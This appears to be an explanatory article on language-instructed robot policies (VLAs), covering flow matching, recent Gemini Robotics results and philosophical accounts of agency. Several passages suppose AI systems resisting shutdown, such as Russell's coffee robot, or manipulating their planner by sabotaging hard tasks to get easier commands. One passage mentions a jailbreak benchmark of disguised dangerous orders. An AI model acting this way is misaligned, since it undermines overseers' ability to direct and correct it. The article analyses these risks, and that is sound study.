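# Instruction-conditioned robot policies and whether externally supplied goals count as agency

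## How language-instructed robot policies work

An instruction-conditioned policy is a neural network that controls a robot from short commands in plain language. It takes in the command, the current camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and it outputs the robot's next movements. Google, Nvidia and the start-up Physical Intelligence build these networks for robot arms and, increasingly, for humanoids. A command such as "pick up the bowl" usually takes a few seconds to carry out. The next command then comes from a person or from a second model that has divided a longer job into steps.

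Whether such a network pursues its own goals or only executes goals that others supply depends partly on what "goal" means and partly on how the network works. The second question is easier, and the answer to the first depends on it.

### The parts and their names

In robotics, a *policy* is the function that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. The term does not imply deliberation, since even a thermostat has a policy in this sense. The *observation* is the sensor data at one moment. Here it consists of one or more camera images and the joint state, which lists the angle of each joint and the opening of each gripper. The *instruction* is the command in words. An *action* is a target for the joints at a single tick of the robot's control clock, which may tick dozens of times a second. Running a large network at every tick would be slow and tends to make the motion jerky, so current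 policies output a short sequence of future actions at once, called an *action chunk*. The *planner*, or orchestrator, is the model or person that breaks a task into short commands, called *subtask instructions*, and decides when to issue the next one.

In symbols, the policy is a conditional probability distribution:

$$p(a_t, \ldots, a_{t+H} \mid I_t, q_t, \ell)$$

The vertical bar means "given". The inputs are on its right: the images $I_t$ and joint state $q_t$ at the present tick $t$, and the instruction $\ell$. The chunk is on its left and consists of the actions from now until $H$ ticks later. At 50 ticks a second, a chunk of 50 actions covers one second. The $p$ means that the inputs make some movements likely and others unlikely, rather than fixing a single movement.

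The formula's omissions matter as much as its contents for the question of goals. It does not include earlier images or commands, although some newer systems add a memory that supplies them. It also has no term for the outcome. If the command is to pick up a jacket, the inputs represent the gripper holding the jacket only in words.

### One command, from text to motion

A household robot packing a bag for a walk might get the command "pick up the rain jacket" from its planner. The policy that carries out the command will most likely be a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA. Engineers make a VLA by further training a pretrained vision-language model (a large language model that accepts images as well as text) to output robot actions. Many VLAs have two parts, the vision-language model, which serves as the backbone, and a smaller action module. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand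 Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes both parts in two current models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7.

The backbone first splits the command into word fragments and each image into small patches, and assigns each fragment and patch a vector, which is a list of numbers. In π0.5, an image encoder with 400 million parameters processes the images, and a language model with 2.6 billion processes the result together with the text. At each layer, attention mixes information between the vectors, so the vectors for patches showing the jacket can come to include information about the words "rain jacket". The action module of π0.5 has only 300 million parameters and shares its attention layers with the backbone. The connection is narrower in GR00T N1.7, whose action module has 32 layers that alternate between drawing on the backbone and processing the movement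 alone. By default, the words of the command enter only at every fourth layer.

Neither model has a separate component for matching the phrase "rain jacket" to the thing on the chair. As Wulff and Cangelosi point out, that match has to emerge from the backbone's pretraining and whatever robot training followed, and the action module has no other access to the scene. If the backbone's vectors blur the rain jacket with the coat beside it, nothing downstream can separate them again. (Robots of this kind do sometimes move as if the words had been different.)

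The action module now outputs a chunk of targets. Conventional motor controllers convert each target into torque, and the arm moves toward the chair for perhaps a second. The network then runs again on new camera images and the same words, and the next chunk starts from wherever the arm and the jacket now are. If the jacket has slid to the floor, the new chunk can direct the arm there. After several rounds, the gripper has closed on the fabric and lifted it, and the planner, which also receives camera images, issues the next command, "put the rain jacket in the bag".

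In the basic design, the policy predicts each chunk separately from one moment's inputs, and only the scene and the unchanged instruction connect one chunk to the next. To a bystander, though, the robot seems to want the jacket and to keep adjusting until it has it.

### How noise becomes a movement

The first VLA, Google's RT-2 of July 2023, produced its movements as text. Lee (2026) describes the control loop in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. Google sent the model a camera image and a prompt asking what the robot should do to carry out the command. The model returned a string of eight numbers, which set the gripper's position, its angle and how far it opened. The arm moved a few inches and the camera took another picture. This cycle repeated dozens of times for one command.

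π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 generate a whole chunk at once, by a method called flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement through a series of small corrections. In training, the software takes a recorded chunk $x_1$ from a demonstration and a chunk of pure noise $x_0$, and mixes them in a random proportion $s$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_s = (1-s)\,x_0 + s\,x_1$$

The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the value of $s$ and the backbone's vectors $o$, and has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the recording. Its error is the squared distance from the right answer:

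$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(x_s, s, o) - (x_1 - x_0)\rVert^2$$

If the noise value for one joint is −0.4 and the recorded value is 0.6, the mixture at the halfway point, $s = 0.5$, is 0.1, and the network should predict a direction of 1.0, the recorded value minus the noise. When the robot is at work, it has no recording, so the network starts from fresh noise, predicts a direction, shifts the chunk a little way along it and repeats this, perhaps ten times, until the chunk is a usable trajectory. The noise helps when demonstrations differ. If one demonstrator picks up a jacket by the collar and another by the sleeve, a network that simply predicted their average would send the gripper to a point between the two. With flow matching, one draw of noise can lead to the collar and another to the sleeve.

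### Two ways to train a policy

Flow matching on recorded chunks is a form of *imitation learning*, which trains a policy to reproduce recorded demonstrations. People usually supply the demonstrations by teleoperation, steering the robot by remote control while a computer logs the images, joint positions and movements. For RT-2, according to Lee, workers did this more than 130,000 times, with 13 robots, over 17 months. The training signal is the distance between the predicted movement and the recorded one. It does not include whether the robot lifted the jacket off the chair, although the robot usually did so in the recordings. *Reinforcement learning* trains a policy on a score for the outcomes of its own behaviour. The robot attempts the task, in reality or in simulation, and a person or a program scores the attempt, for instance with 1 if the gripper holds the jacket at the end and 0 if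 it does not. The training algorithm then makes the movements that preceded high scores more likely. Formally, it tries to raise the expected value of $\sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k}$, where $r$ is the score at each tick and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later scores count for less. Developers can combine the two methods, with imitation first and reinforcement afterwards.

### From RT-2 to the models of late 2026

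Before RT-2, Google had divided the work between two models. In March 2023 it announced PaLM-E, a vision-language model with 12 billion parameters that wrote commands such as "move the blue block to the left" for a second, smaller model on the robot to carry out. The RT-2 team removed the smaller model and trained PaLM-E to output the movements itself. RT-2 could act on words that occurred in none of its robot recordings. When told to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, it moved the can to her photograph, because its underlying vision-language model had learned her name and face from the internet. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) presented a vision-language-action model (VLA) built on Gemini 2.0 that could learn a new short task from as few as 100 demonstrations. It also presented a separate model for reasoning about physical scenes, Gemini Robotics-ER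 (for "embodied reasoning"). By that September, the company was again dividing the work, pairing a VLA with the next version of ER, which Google DeepMind (2025) described as the model that makes detailed, multi-step plans. Carolina Parada, the company's head of robotics, said in a press briefing that earlier models had done well at "one instruction at a time" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The July 2026 generation extended the VLA's control to whole humanoid bodies, and its planner, ER 2, handles tasks that last several minutes, according to Google DeepMind (2026).

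Google DeepMind released the newest VLA in this line, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable. It controls robots ranging from table-top arms to full humanoids. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, lists hands with 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). The company tested the model on more than 200 tasks. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that, overall, success rates rose by 30 to 100 per cent over earlier models and the robots worked 20 to 30 per cent faster. A Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), relays the company's figures for single tasks.

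| Task | Earlier baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take a hanging cup down and set it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

Relative gain is undefined for a baseline of zero, so the range of 30 to 100 per cent presumably describes groups of tasks. The results for single tasks are more informative, because they show that the same model never failed with the tongs but folded trousers successfully less than half the time. Gemini Robotics 2.5 also has a mechanism, separate from the command, that adjusts the robot's movements during a task to avoid hazards. According to 智东西, the mechanism raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33 per cent near obstacles and by 43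 per cent near people.

Google DeepMind and the robot maker Apptronik also tested the model at two working Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The humanoid Apollo 2 picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line required, with a success rate of 96 per cent. This is a proof of concept, and 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number or length of the trials. The same report attributes the 96 per cent to two models, with ER tracking the overall workflow and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moving the arms and hands. So the success rate is not evidence that the VLA can keep track of an order of work.

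### The argument that such a policy has no goals of its own

The Mercedes pilot makes it tempting to conclude that the VLA is a very good pair of hands and that any goals are elsewhere. Spelled out, the argument is this:

1. The command comes from outside. A person or a planner chooses it, and the policy does not.
2. The command covers only seconds of behaviour.
3. Nothing carries over from one command to the next.
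4. Therefore the policy has no goal of its own.
5. Therefore it has no reason to gather resources or to resist changes to itself.

The last line is the one that matters for safety. Writers on AI risk have long argued that most long-term goals, whatever their content, make power and survival useful. A system with a goal for next year is more likely to achieve it if it still exists then, still has the same goal, and controls more money, computing power or influence than it does now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea *instrumental convergence*. The usefulness of power follows from the goal together with a good enough model of how the world works, so nobody has to build in a desire for power. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off on the way, and that alone gives it a reason to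 avoid being switched off.

This reasoning applies only if the system favours some outcome for long enough that preparation is useful, and can work out which preparations would help. A policy whose objective ends when the gripper holds the jacket would gain nothing from a larger bank balance or from stopping an engineer who plans to retrain it tomorrow. Both might help a policy with a *persistent objective*, which is an outcome that it goes on favouring when the instruction, the scene or the planner changes.

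A robot with no objective of its own can still do damage if somebody orders it to, and developers test for that directly. Alongside the new VLA, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred prompts that disguise dangerous orders as normal requests. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, withstood 99.5 per cent of these attacks, against 82 per cent for ER 2. Good scores on such a test show that a model refuses dangerous orders, but the test doesn't measure whether a policy would favour an outcome that nobody ordered.

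### Where the argument is open to doubt

The command comes from outside the robot, but it may not determine what the robot does. Wulff and Cangelosi start from the worry that vision-language-action models (VLAs) may rely largely on visual cues and superficial correlations. A policy with a strong *scene habit*, a tendency to repeat the behaviour that training paired with a scene, would reach for the jacket on the chair whatever the planner had written. The behaviour would then originate inside the network, although such a habit is far from being a goal. An externally supplied goal also may not rule out agency, since people often take on goals from employers and parents and are still considered agents.

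The claim that a command covers only seconds may be going out of date. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes a July 2026 demonstration in which Apollo 2 received one instruction, to put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot fetched the can from a table across the room, carried it to the shelves and crouched to set it in the bin. If no planner split the instruction into smaller ones, a single command covered two walks, a grasp and a placement. It is unclear how long a command would have to last before the argument fails, and duration alone may not settle the question.

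"Nothing carries over" fits the formula for the policy, which has terms only for the present moment. Memory systems are the obvious exception. The network's parameters are a less obvious one, because the same parameters process every command, from the rain jacket to the brackets. If training left a tendency in those parameters, it would be present for every command, even if the policy remembered nothing.

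Even if all three premises hold, they describe what goes into the policy and for how long. They don't establish that the policy has no goal of its own, because that depends on what training has produced inside it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes, might leave the policy with a preference for those outcomes even when no command mentions them. The conclusion could also be correct about the policy but misleading about the robot as a whole, which may have a goal because the planner keeps one.

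The final step doesn't follow, because a system with no goal of its own can still have reasons to gather resources or resist change. In Russell's example, the coffee robot's goal came from somebody else. A system with a supplied goal still has reasons to stay switched on if the goal lasts long enough and the system can look far enough ahead.

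## What would make a goal the robot policy's own

A supplied goal can still guide a system, as the coffee robot's does, so "its own goal" can't just mean a goal that nobody supplied. The phrase covers three separate questions: where the goal came from, where it is located while the system acts on it, and how long it lasts when circumstances change. A few familiar cases show that a goal can count as the system's own in one of these respects but not in another.

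| Case | Where the goal came from | Where it resides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee preparing the annual accounts | A manager | The employee's memory and plans | When the accounts are finished or the employee quits |
| A rat looking for food | Natural selection | The rat's nervous system | Hunger returns throughout the rat's life |
| A thermostat at 20 °C | Whoever turned the dial | The dial | When somebody turns the dial again |
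| A VLA with the command "pick up the cup" | The planner | The text that the software sends to the network at each run | When the planner replaces the text |

### Origin settles little

An accountant can pursue a goal that a manager assigned, and a rat pursues food without having chosen to be hungry. Dennett (1988) extends the point with a thought experiment in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*. Someone who wants to see the year 2401 has to spend the intervening centuries asleep in a capsule, and builds a robot to carry the capsule around and keep it powered and protected. The robot must find energy, foresee dangers and perhaps bargain with other robots that have similar missions. Its ultimate goal comes entirely from its designer, but it works out subsidiary goals for itself, and some of these may lead to century-long projects. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon the mission.

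Dennett argues that human beings are in the same position. According to the biologist Richard Dawkins, natural selection built people as machines for preserving genes, yet their interests can diverge from those of their genes. Anyone who says the robot has no real goals because a designer supplied them has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to people. One possible answer is that natural selection, unlike a designer, has no intentions to pass on. Dennett admits that it sounds odd to derive human purposes from genes, which have purposes only in a metaphorical sense. His argument is directly about whether an artefact's internal states have meaning, but it also applies to goals.

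The sleeper's robot holds its goal internally and keeps it for four centuries while its designer is unconscious. A basic VLA keeps the goal "pick up the cup" only while something outside the network continues to supply the words. If the software deleted them halfway through a reach, the arm would finish the current chunk of actions, and the network's next run would have only the images and the joint state as input. The robot might still grasp the cup, because a gripper hovering over a cup resembles many recorded moments that ended in a grasp, but it would be responding to the scene rather than to a retained goal. The network's parameters do store how "pick up" and "cup" relate to images and movements. But this knowledge serves every command that uses either word, including "put down the cup", and doesn't favour picking the cup up over putting it down.

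A thermostat stores its setting internally for years, but few people would say it has a goal in any interesting sense. So it also matters how a system pursues its target, and the main accounts of agency disagree about that.

### Dennett and the success of prediction

Dennett's account is the most permissive. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing works as designed, which is how people predict what an alarm clock will do. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. For Dennett, if this strategy reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, the system really has beliefs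 and desires, and there is no deeper fact to look for.

The intentional stance can be applied to anything, but it doesn't always tell us something new. Dennett suggests that a lectern could count as desiring above all to stay where it is. The resulting prediction would come true every time, but it adds nothing because everybody already knew that the lectern would stay put. The stance is more useful for a VLA reaching for a cup. If somebody nudges the cup to the left in mid-reach, an observer who assumes that the arm is trying to get the cup will predict that the gripper turns left, without knowing the joint angles or parameters. The success of that prediction is an objective fact, even though the observer chose to adopt the stance.

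The VLA also has a stronger claim to having a goal than the thermostat does. The thermostat's two or three states could equally well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so it is a stretch to call them beliefs about heat. Dennett argues that as a system gains more ways to sense and act, it becomes harder to find another job that its internal states would fit. The internal states of a network that connects camera images, English words and a gripper would fit few other jobs. By this standard, the VLA has the goal of getting the cup while the command is in force, to the extent that the predictions hold.

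The arm may be after the cup, or it may simply be moving as the demonstrators moved in similar scenes. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour when the cup is nudged. Their predictions differ when the cup is under an upturned bowl, or when a box blocks the way and no demonstrator ever pushed a box aside. If the gripper keeps bumping into the box, "it is after the cup" no longer helps predict what the arm will do. On Dennett's account, then, whether the policy has a goal is a matter of degree, which experiments can settle and for which researchers have devised formal measures. Even complete success in these experiments would show only a string of brief goals, because the arm would normally stop favouring the cup once the planner had written "wipe the table".

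### Desires, beliefs and commitments

Many philosophers require more than successful prediction. On the theory associated with Donald Davidson, a movement is an intentional action if a desire and a belief cause it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this kind of theory as possibly the most widely accepted account of intentional action. In an example from Liljeholm's *Agency and goal-directed choice* (2021), a person's reach toward an item on a desk is an action if its causes are a desire to have the hand next to the item and a belief that moving the arm will put it there. The vague condition "in the right way" excludes cases in which the desire and the belief unnerve the person so much that the arm makes the same movement in a spasm.

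For the cup, the network would need one state that represents the cup in the gripper as something to bring about, and another that represents the movement as the means. The network's representation of the instruction looks like a candidate for the first, since it helps to cause the movement. But representing a command isn't the same as wanting what it describes. A person can read "keep off the grass" and understand it without wanting to keep off the grass. A desire also combines with whatever beliefs are available. Someone who wants a cup will open the cupboard if they learn that there is one inside, and may look for another if they hear that it is cracked.

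The belief is harder to find, because in the basic design the action module turns noise into a trajectory without predicting what the trajectory will do to the cup. The network may have learned to represent that effect as well, but its training doesn't require it. So on Davidson's theory, the VLA does not act intentionally unless it contains such a representation. This conclusion depends on the demanding premise that action needs mental causes with the right content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that beings incapable of intentional action still seem capable of genuine agency.

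Michael Bratman, another philosopher of action, objected that an intention involves a commitment that desires and beliefs leave out. Someone who intends to catch the nine o'clock train has settled what to do. They work out the means, such as setting an alarm, and rule out plans that conflict with it. They also don't reconsider each time staying in bed sounds attractive.

The VLA has very little of this. If the text changes from "pick up the cup" to "pick up the bowl", the next chunk heads for the bowl, and no earlier decision prevents the switch. The policy does show something faintly like commitment when two grasps are possible. Once the noise has sent the gripper toward the handle, the following chunks tend to continue that way, but only because the arm is now closer to the handle. If the arm is returned to its starting point, the choice begins again. The planner's text stays fixed while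 the arm tries and fails, so Bratman's conditions fit the planner better than the policy. Adding memory would not be enough to give the policy an intention, because it could remember the command to pick up the cup and still drop that goal as soon as the text changed.

### Norms that come from the system itself

The strictest account comes from theorists of living systems. *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, sets three conditions. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to draw the line (individuality). It must at least sometimes be the one that adjusts its interaction with the environment (asymmetry). It must make those adjustments according to norms that arise from its own organisation (normativity). A bacterium swimming toward food meets all three conditions, because its metabolism continually rebuilds it, membrane included,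 and swimming helps keep that process going. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease meet the first two, since the body is an individual and produces the movement, but fail the third because they don't follow any norm of the person's own.

The arm easily passes the test of asymmetry, since it grasps the cup and not the other way round. Individuality is a problem because the arm may stand in a kitchen while the network runs on a computer elsewhere, and engineers decide which pieces count as "the robot". Barandiaran and colleagues say that observers usually call robots agents only because the parts move as a unit or perform in a way the designer finds useful. The policy fails the test of normativity outright. Dropping the cup is a failure by the standards of the planner and the person who has to clean up, but it doesn't affect whether the policy continues to exist.

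So if norms must grow out of a system's own organisation, the VLA is not an agent. Even on this account, a norm's origin isn't quite decisive, because Barandiaran and colleagues allow that a person can internalise a social norm, provided that the person acts on it and that success or failure affects them. The account could also be right about life and minimal agency and still miss the property that matters for risk. Russell's coffee robot would fail the same test if its body did nothing to rebuild itself, but it would have just as much reason to avoid the off switch.

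### What a policy was selected for

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes a system's *design objectives*, which are what designers or natural selection shaped it to do well, from the goals that the system itself wants to achieve. Insects, for example, sustain complex societies without understanding what their behaviour accomplishes. Similarly, training may have selected a VLA for reproducing demonstrations, or for getting high scores, without the network representing either as a goal.

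Ngo then lists six traits that together make a system goal-directed. He treats each as a spectrum and doesn't claim that the list is complete.

| Trait | Meaning | A VLA of the basic design, reaching for a cup |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | It understands that it is part of the world and affects it | It receives its own joint positions, which requires no wider understanding |
| Planning | It considers many possible courses of behaviour, including long ones | It generates one chunk, usually about a second long |
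| Consequentialism | It chooses by the value of the outcomes | No step compares outcomes |
| Scale | Distant and long-term effects influence its choice | It deals with one table for a few seconds |
| Coherence | The whole system works toward a single plan | Successive chunks usually fit together within one command |
| Flexibility | It adapts its plans when circumstances change | It can follow a cup that slides, but an unfamiliar obstacle may defeat it |

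This makes the VLA a weak agent whose main strength is some flexibility. A car's satellite navigation is arguably more consequentialist. Ngo considers such software consequentialist to a limited degree because it accounts for congestion when rerouting drivers, whereas the VLA can reach for a cup without comparing anything.

This verdict assumes that a system's goals depend on how it selects its behaviour, so behaviour alone can't establish them. The entries for the VLA describe what its design requires, and a network can learn to do more. Ngo expects that an artificial general intelligence would plan with an implicit model of the world even if nobody gave it an explicit one. But he also argues that agency is a set of capabilities that won't arise unless training selects for them. Training a network to pick up cups for a few seconds at a time puts little pressure on it to develop the traits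 of planning and scale.

### Whether the history of learning matters

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that agency depends on the kind of learning that produced the behaviour. The learning must be sensitive to *instrumental value*, meaning that it must respond to how the system's outputs change its later inputs and must favour outputs that contribute to success over a whole episode.

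Suppose again that a box stands in front of the cup. Pushing it aside earns no score, but it makes the grasp possible. One standard method of reinforcement learning, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future score from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $R$ is the immediate score, $s'$ is the new situation, $a'$ is the best action there, and $\gamma$ discounts later scores. For example, pushing the box might have an immediate score of 0 and an estimate that starts at 0, but make possible a grasp with an estimated value of 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the estimate for pushing goes up because pushing makes the grasp possible.

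A policy can learn the same push by imitation, but for a different reason. The demonstrator pushed the box because doing so helped achieve a goal, but training adjusts the network to match the recorded push without taking into account whether it helps. The network's output during training has no effect on the next image it receives. Butlin concludes that systems that copy an agent's behaviour in this way are not agents, however exact the copy.

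A VLA trained only on demonstrations therefore has no goals in Butlin's sense. Reinforcement learning would gradually make it an agent, and it would remain one after training ended. On this account, agency depends on history as well as present dispositions, so, strangely, two networks with identical parameters could differ in whether they are agents. Butlin likewise accepts that "swampman", the philosophers' imaginary replica of a human being that forms by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. This criterion is unsuitable for judging danger, since identical parameters in identical circumstances give the same distribution of movements, including any harmful ones. For that purpose, the training history is useful as evidence of what the parameters contain.

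Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, prefers an account that leaves origins largely open, and replaces the yes-or-no question with a profile along five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness* in its minimal form means seeking certain states in many kinds of situation and maintaining them against disturbance. An arm that follows a moving cup, and holds on to it, shows some of this.
- *Autonomy* is the ability to function without somebody's intervention. Dung gives ChatGPT a low rating because it does nothing until a prompt arrives, and a VLA waiting for a command is in the same position.
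- *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world directly. Here the VLA beats any chatbot, though less clearly if a person has to supervise and correct it.
- *Planning* requires at least a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which Dung takes from Butlin. Imitation alone would not supply it.
- *Intentionality* means acting for reasons. Dung's proposal for meeting it, which combines beliefs with the ability to reflect on one's reasons, is far beyond what picking up a cup requires.

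On Dung's account, a system fails to be an agent only if it lacks even minimal goal-directedness, so the VLA is an agent, though one that is strong in efficacy and weak in most other respects. This relies on Dennett's premise that, at the lowest level, a system counts as goal-directed if attributing goals to it is useful. Of the weaknesses in this profile, low autonomy comes closest to the idea that the goal isn't the policy's own, but it captures that idea poorly. A timer that sent "pick up the cup" every ten minutes would make the robot as a whole more autonomous without changing the network.

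### Habit and goal-directed action

Dung reserves the higher level of goal-directedness for systems that meet a standard from animal psychology. Psychologists call an action *goal-directed* when it depends on what the animal currently knows about the consequences and how much it currently wants them. A *habit* is a response that a situation triggers because the response was rewarded there in the past. Both kinds of behavior may have begun with reward, and they look the same as long as nothing changes.

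The knowledge involved in goal-directed action includes whether acting makes any difference. Liljeholm gives an early formula for this:

$$\Delta P = p(r \mid a) - p(r \mid \text{not } a)$$

If a food pellet arrives in 60 per cent of the minutes in which a rat presses a lever and in 10 per cent of the others, $\Delta P$ is 0.5. If pellets arrive in 60 per cent of the minutes whether or not the rat presses, $\Delta P$ is zero and pressing gains the rat nothing. The other ingredient is how much the rat values the pellet at that moment, which psychologists test for by *outcome devaluation*.

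The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic version in 1981. Rats first learned to press a lever for food. Then, with the lever absent, the experimenters paired the food with an injection that made the rats ill, until they avoided the food. Finally the rats got the lever back, but pressing it now delivered nothing, so they couldn't learn afresh that it led to something nasty. The rats pressed less, so they must have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever brought this food and that the food was now bad. In later work by Adams, rats with much more practice at the lever kept pressing after the same treatment, because their pressing had become a habit.

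A VLA could obey every new command purely by habit, so obedience alone doesn't show that it passes such a test. If it leaves the cup alone when told to, it may look as if the cup has lost its value, but the command has also changed the network's input. A habit can depend on a combination of cues, in this case the scene and the words. Drivers, for example, brake at red lights and go at green ones largely by habit. Since the basic design has no separate place for the value of an outcome, habit is a reasonable first hypothesis about a VLA. Training might have produced something more than habit, but to detect it, a robot version of the test would have to lower an outcome's value without giving the policy a new cue.

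Persistence alone doesn't show that a robot has a goal, because a habit can also produce it. An arm with a strong scene habit may grab the cup day after day. If something blocked its usual route, it would still make the same movement, whereas a system that favoured having the cup in its gripper would try another route. A habit also gives a system no reason to prepare for the future, so the overtrained rat has no use for a second lever.

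Accounts of agency differ on how much the distinction between goal-directed and habitual behaviour matters. *Agency as a functional kind*, published in *Mind & Language* in February 2026, treats the ability to model the outcomes of alternative actions as the essential property of an agent, so a purely habitual VLA would not be an agent. Butlin counts systems trained by Q-learning as agents, even though they would be habitual by Dung's distinction. He notes that his sense of "goal" is not meant to distinguish goal-directed from habitual behaviour.

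### Is doing as it is told a goal?

So far the candidate goal has been the cup, but someone who rejects the "no goals" view can propose another: the policy's one constant goal is to do as it is told. This goal would reside in the parameters, stay the same for every command, and survive a change of scene or planner, as a persistent objective should. It would come from the developers, but a goal's origin does little to settle whether it is the policy's own. Dennett mentions a similar case, a computer that answers questions from an encyclopaedia. On the view he goes on to attack, the machine has no goals of its own except an artificial, derived one of answering correctly. If derived goals can be real goals, that exception greatly weakens the claim that the machine has no goals of its own.

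The reply is that carrying out instructions and wanting them satisfied lead to different behaviour. Write $\ell_k$ for the $k$-th command. A system that wanted its instructions satisfied would favour a high total of

$$U = \sum_k \mathbf{1}[\text{the result satisfies } \ell_k]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Such a system can raise $U$ by carrying out its commands well. It can also raise $U$ by getting easier commands. Suppose that it succeeds with cups 95 per cent of the time and with folding trousers 40 per cent of the time, as Gemini Robotics 2.5 did with trousers. If dropping the trousers behind the sofa leads the planner to ask for a cup instead, the expected gain is 0.55 of a success. The system would also have reason to encourage a long run of trivial commands, and to stop anybody from cutting off the supply.

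A policy that only maps commands and images to movements has no reason to influence which command it receives. It outputs a folding movement for one command and a grasp for another, and it gains nothing from receiving the easier one. Unless saying that the policy "wants to obey" helps us predict something more, such as attempts to influence the planner, it adds as little as saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is.

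This reply rules out a single lifelong goal of having instructions satisfied, but not the premise that each command brings its own brief goal. A system might want the present command satisfied and be indifferent to which command comes next. It would have no reason to hide the trousers in the hope of better commands later. But for a few seconds it might have a reason to stop the planner from cancelling the command about the cup, which is a small-scale version of the coffee robot's predicament. Such a system would remain ready to take up goals from one command to the next, but that readiness isn't itself an outcome the system favours.

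The fact that a policy doesn't try to influence the planner is also weak evidence, by itself, that the policy has no goal of its own. It may not know enough about the planner to influence it. Or its goal may be to carry out whatever the planner independently chooses, and steering that choice would defeat the goal. Ngo makes the general point that a highly agentic system whose goal was to remain subordinate to humans might never seek influence.

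Butlin argues that a language model trained only to predict text can't learn to exploit the effects of its outputs on later inputs, because its outputs had no such effects during training. The same holds for imitation learning from robot recordings, because the commands are in the data before the network produces any movement. Reinforcement learning on one command at a time lets the policy's movements change the images that follow, but not the next command. To reward the policy for influencing later commands, developers would have to let the planner react to the policy and add up the score over many commands. The case against a general goal of obedience is therefore strongest for VLAs trained by imitation alone.

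Even for VLAs, the argument has a gap. Their pretraining text includes plenty about how people influence those who direct them, but that knowledge would affect the robot only if it influenced an action module that was itself trained to copy recorded movements.

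## How far the instruction decides what the robot does

The argument that a robot policy has no goals of its own depends on the assumption that the command determines which outcome the robot works toward. If so, changing the planner's text from "pick up the cup" to "pick up the bowl" should make the arm turn to the bowl. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this by changing the words but not the scene. In scenes the policy was trained on, the arm often still goes for the cup.

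### Asking for a different object

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran the most direct test, mostly in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks in which one robot arm handles household objects. Developers usually fine-tune a policy, or train it further, on LIBERO's own demonstrations before testing it there. In one suite, LIBERO-Object, each scene comes with a single demonstrated task, such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". Jiang and colleagues kept the objects and the arm where they were and replaced "ketchup" with the name of another object in the scene, such as the milk. The arm could reach every alternative, and all of them occurred in the training data, so neither distance nor unfamiliarity could explain a failure.

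The team tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two *world-action models*, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn during training to predict how the camera images will change. The team recorded whether the arm went for an object (made a committed approach or tried to handle it) and whether it finished the task with that object. They repeated the test with the two VLAs on a real arm in six scenes.

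| Setting | Model | Went for the requested object | Finished with it | Went for the original object | Finished with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real arm | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
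| Real arm | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

In simulation, the arm went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials, and for the one named in the changed command in only 0.5 to 13.0 per cent. It usually put the wrong object in the basket without difficulty, so clumsiness doesn't explain the failures. Learning to predict images didn't help, since both world-action models followed the changed command less often than π0.5 did.

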